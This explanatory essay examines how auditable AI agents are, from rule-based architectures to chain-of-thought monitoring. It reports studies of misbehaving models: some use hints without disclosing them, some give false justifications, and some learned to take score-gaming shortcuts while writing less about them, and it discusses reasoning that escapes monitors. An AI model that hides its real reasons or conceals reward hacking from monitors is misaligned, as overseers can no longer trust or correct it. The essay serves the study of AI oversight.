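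CoALA is a framework for describing and designing agents, so it includes no measurements. It is useful to an auditor mainly because it separates the parts of an agent that people can read from the parts they can't. An agent's procedural knowledge is partly in readable code and partly in the numbers inside the language model. In TacAir-Soar, all of that knowledge was in rules that a programmer could read. Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is riskier than letting it store new facts, because the agent may introduce bugs or undermine what its designers intended.

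James Kirk, Robert Wray, John Laird and a colleague built a working hybrid, which they described in 2023. A simulated robot run by a Soar agent has to learn a job such as tidying a kitchen, and it asks a language model what to do with each object. The agent works through these steps:

1. It asks for several possible goals, such as "the mug is in the dishwasher".
2. It checks whether it understands the words, can find the objects mentioned, and could physically do what the goal requires.
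3. If a goal fails, it tells the model what was wrong and asks for a better one.
4. It has the model choose among the goals that passed, and a person can approve or reject the choice.

The robot completed between 77% and 94% of its tasks without a person's help, depending on the job, and all of them with help. People mostly had to say yes or no instead of explaining what they wanted. An auditor could see which suggestions the agent rejected and why, because Soar made those checks with explicit knowledge. But the checks establish only that the robot can do something, not that it should, so a suggestion to store a clean mug in the refrigerator would pass every check. A bad suggestion can also persist after the conversation that produced it, because a Soar agent may turn it into a rule.

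Work with ACT-R has instead put the human-like procedure inside the language model. In 2024 Siyu Wu and colleagues converted the internal decision process of an ACT-R model into numbers and used them to train additional layers of a language model for decisions about manufacturing. The resulting system made better predictions than language models that only wrote out their reasoning. It would have some likeness to human thought, but an auditor could no longer read ACT-R's rules or follow a trace of its steps, because the procedure's influence was now in the opaque part of the system.

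Wray, Kirk and Laird returned to the subject in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025). They identified patterns that researchers had arrived at independently in older architectures, such as breaking a goal into smaller goals, and looked for them in language agents. They suggested that an agent missing one of these patterns might have a weakness. An auditor could use the patterns to decide what to test, but the paper is about building more capable agents and doesn't test whether people can audit them.

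### Accuracy is easier to measure than auditability

Nearly all of this work measures how often a system gets the right answer, but a few studies came closer to measuring what an auditor needs. In *AI Chains* (2022), Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had 20 people use a language model both in a single step and as a series of visible steps they could edit. With the visible steps, participants produced better work and rated the system as more transparent and easier to control. But people's opinion of an explanation has been a poor guide to how many faults it helps them find.

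Reppert and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and others in which people could ask a model smaller questions before deciding whether to trust its main answer. This helped them judge when the model was correct, which is close to an auditor's job. In 2023, Anthropic researchers led by Ansh Radhakrishnan had separate copies of a model answer the parts of a question without seeing the whole. When the researchers tampered with the recorded steps, the final answer changed more often than it did with ordinary written reasoning, so the steps were better evidence of what had produced the answer. However, the answers were somewhat less accurate.

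None of these studies compared human-like steps with unfamiliar ones that were just as explicit. Ought's records of model calls clearly helped its own developers find failing steps, but we don't yet know whether a stranger could do the same without the answers. A stranger may also have a lot to read, since ICE can display runs of hundreds or thousands of model calls. Reviewing 1,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

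### Fixed steps against free planning

The alternative to fixed steps is to give a model a goal and some tools and let it plan its own work. For a while, fixed steps competed well. In *Agentless* (2024), Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues tested a program that repaired software faults by narrowing down the location of the fault, writing several possible repairs, and using tests to choose one. It fixed 32% of 300 real faults, more than any open-source agent that planned its own work at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 each.

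Better models changed the comparison. On a related set of 500 faults, the same fixed procedure with a model from 2024 repaired about half. By late 2025, an agent of roughly 100 lines of code was repairing more than 70% by giving a newer model a command line and letting it plan the work. It is unknown how much of that gap is due to the newer model. Still, the builders no longer needed an elaborate procedure to get good results, and a fixed one can hinder the model when a task doesn't go as expected.

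Reppert and colleagues had predicted this. They thought that dividing tasks worked better in early 2023 only because language models were weak. They expected that, without better tools for building programs that divide tasks, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They used "outcome-based training" to mean rewarding a model for its results, and "process supervision" to mean having it work through steps that people understand and can check. If they were right, a company that keeps its system divided into readable steps will have to accept weaker performance or spend more on building it.

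The fixed program still has one clear advantage, because an auditor can say before it runs what it will never do. If the program that reads medical studies has no code for sending email, it won't send any, whatever the model writes in step 6. An owner can similarly limit a free agent by withholding tools and permissions. But within those limits, the agent's plan doesn't exist until it starts work, so the auditor has to rely on the log of its actions and whatever reasoning it wrote along the way.

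## Does reasoning written in words make a language model auditable?

An agent that plans its own work usually writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts or answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It goes step by step and often reads like a person working through a problem. It seems at first to give an auditor much of what Conjecture wanted, in the most capable models and without anyone having to write rules.

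A language model's reasoning resembles a person's because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions and arguments. It produces text one token at a time, basing each token on all the text before it, so it can build on what it has already written. A model that is multiplying 47 by 6 and has written "40 times 6 is 240" can use the 240 later, as a person would use a figure on scrap paper. Developers train reasoning models further by rewarding right answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this training effectively searches for the reasoning text most useful for reaching a rewarded answer.

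But nothing in this process requires the written reasoning to include what caused the answer. A model carries out billions of calculations to produce each token, and the reader sees only the token. Something in the user's question can affect the answer through those calculations without appearing in the reasoning. The reward doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for a right answer whether the reasoning includes the real cause, a different one or none.

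A language model produces its chain of thought in the same way as its answer. The chain of thought can omit a cause or supply a plausible one that had no effect, as people often do when they explain their own choices. A rule trace, by contrast, records the rules a program used. MYCIN's history tree included rule 395 because the program had just used that rule, so the tree couldn't include a rule that had played no part.

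### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a pharmacy asks a language model whether to accept a box of vaccines whose temperature log peaked at 9 °C, and the model rejects it. The pharmacy asks again, with a line added to the delivery note saying that head office wants the box accepted. This time the model accepts the box, reasoning that temperature loggers can be off by a degree. If the added line changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful. An auditor who saw only the second run might well find the point about loggers sensible.

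Researchers have to estimate the extra line's effect from many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It might sometimes accept the box without the line, just as some students would have said "Tide" anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, published a way to make such estimates less sensitive to noise, along with most of the datasets from OpenAI's own tests, so outside auditors can repeat part of the company's work.

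Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests of two reasoning models, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions that contained hints. In some, the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In others, the answer appeared in fake metadata, or the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

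Unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hints to save space. An auditor therefore can't assume that a long, careful argument is complete.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would leave less out. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Often they gave a false justification instead. In one example, the question is what increases the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the model writes a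 long explanation of why fish is right.

These were artificial tests of two models that are now old. Anthropic also acknowledges that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. And a hint test works only when the hint changes the answer, so it can't be used to test a model that ignores hints.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different kind of argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. An auditor who read either argument alone might find it reasonable. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

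Researchers can also change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If someone changes the 240 in the multiplication to 250 and the model then answers 292, it was using that line. But a model can pass this test and fail the one that changes the question. For example, it might rely on every sentence it wrote about temperature loggers, even though it wrote them only because of what head office wanted.

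### When the model needs the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations argue for reading this text anyway. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as it does with every known method of oversight, but consider the method promising because the text can reveal an intention to misbehave. They recommend using it alongside other methods, and warn that developers could easily lose this method through decisions made for other reasons.

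Difficult tasks provide some of the best support for their view. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that a study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model may be able to use a hint without writing anything, but a long calculation has intermediate results that the model must keep somewhere, and the text is a convenient place. People, too, report their thinking best when they have to hold the intermediate steps in mind.

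Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions seems to conflict with this, but both findings could be right. A hard multiple-choice question becomes easy if someone supplies the answer, and the model then has less need to work anything out in writing.

OpenAI's 2025 study measured a slightly different quality, monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor, such as another AI model, can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, for instance whether it cheated. The reasoning doesn't have to describe everything that happened inside the model, as long as it reveals what the auditor wants to know. In that respect, monitorability is easier to achieve than faithfulness, but *Lie to Me* cites evidence that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

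The study used 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some changed the agent's situation, as a hint test does, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, so that experts could list the steps a model must have taken. The rest checked whether the monitor could predict something measurable about the result. OpenAI scored monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

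In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. One test of sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy) was a clear exception, with very low scores.

OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. Monitors got more information from the reply and the reasoning behind it than from the reply alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a similar gap between reasoning and answers in models that anyone can download. An outside auditor who gets only the answers therefore has weaker evidence than the developer, who can also read the reasoning.

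Even an informative chain of thought helps with only some audit tasks. It can give an auditor a good lead on why a model made a decision or on a possible fault. But it exists only for cases the model has already handled. An auditor can read rule 1 of the vaccine program and predict what will happen to tomorrow's box, but a chain of thought about an earlier box may not apply to the new one. After the developer retrains the model, the auditor has to collect new examples.

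### A penalty for the wrong thing

In October 2026, Google described a training run that shows how a model's written reasoning can become less informative (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The company penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

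Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often associated words appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown. Reading every word would have helped, but less than at the start. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions took a shortcut at first, that this number then rose by 26%, and that the auditor noticed every mention.

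| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that take a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts that it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Chance that a solution with no mention takes a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, a solution with clean-looking reasoning would be about four times as likely to contain a shortcut by the end.

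Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures could differ in a larger one. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

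A reader might not have noticed any decline in the text. Reasoning that goes from problem to solution without mentioning a shortcut looks like competent work, and it may look more like good human reasoning than a passage about gaming the score does. A chain of thought can therefore stay readable and human-like while losing the information an auditor needs. This could not have happened to MYCIN's trace, because the program recorded whichever rules it used.

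### Pressures that nobody intended

OpenAI has also committed not to train the reasoning text of its leading models directly. The technology outlet The Decoder reports that the company worries that training a model to write shorter or more readable reasoning could stop the text from reflecting how the model reasons. If so, a developer who tries to make a chain of thought easier to audit may reduce what an audit can reveal about the model's reasoning.

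Other parts of training can have similar effects. OpenAI noted in its 2025 study that length limits encourage a model to write down less of its reasoning, and that the text may also drift at random. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewards can favour motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion shapes the argument, even if nobody grades the reasoning. This analysis of incentives shows why the problem could arise but does not measure how often it does.

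Early measurements were fairly reassuring. In 2025 OpenAI examined two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and found no material loss of monitorability. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models mostly could not shape their reasoning text on request. A model with little control over that text is less able to hide things in it. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more control. According to Cheng, nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

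By November, OpenAI's own researchers had concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control what they wrote. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote.

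The link with text prediction is awkward for developers, because improving prediction is one of the main ways they make models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading companies to publish data on it from their own models. OpenAI's earlier study suggests a partial remedy, using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. In OpenAI's experiments, this slightly reduced capability and used more computing power, but made the reasoning much easier to monitor.

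Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), a Chinese article on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's chain of thought is markedly compressed and harder for people to read, and that OpenAI said it would not accept this trend indefinitely. This problem differs from the one in Google's run, because compressed text may still contain the causes of a decision in a form that people can't follow. Another AI model might be able to interpret the text, but the auditor would then have to trust that model.

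Developers may be able to reverse some of these losses. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

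If a model accepts half of all vaccine boxes, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. Reasoning that lets the reader predict every decision removes all of that uncertainty, while a paragraph repeated for every box removes none. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through compression, and all three became easier to monitor. An auditor would still need other tests, because a reader can predict a decision perfectly from text that gives the wrong reason for it. A reader could tell from the argument about inaccurate loggers that the model would accept the box, but not that head office was the cause.

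### Reasoning without words

A model can reason for longer without writing anything. In an ordinary language model, the numbers representing each token pass once through a stack of layers. A looped model sends them through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This gives it more computation per token, but the intermediate results are numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

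OpenAI has reportedly used such a design in Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that the model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), safety researchers say that the model appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. It is hard for outsiders to measure how much less, because the hidden reasoning leaves no text.

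Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. In 2025, he, Korbak and their co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models were. Constantin writes that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a report to its AI Office. The monitorability chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which gives outsiders some check on the company's own tests.

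When a model reaches a decision without words, an auditor would have to rely on its actions, experiments that change its inputs, and whatever interpretability researchers can recover from its internal numbers. Programs that fix the model's steps from outside would still record each step's input and output, but the model could do much more unrecorded reasoning within each step.
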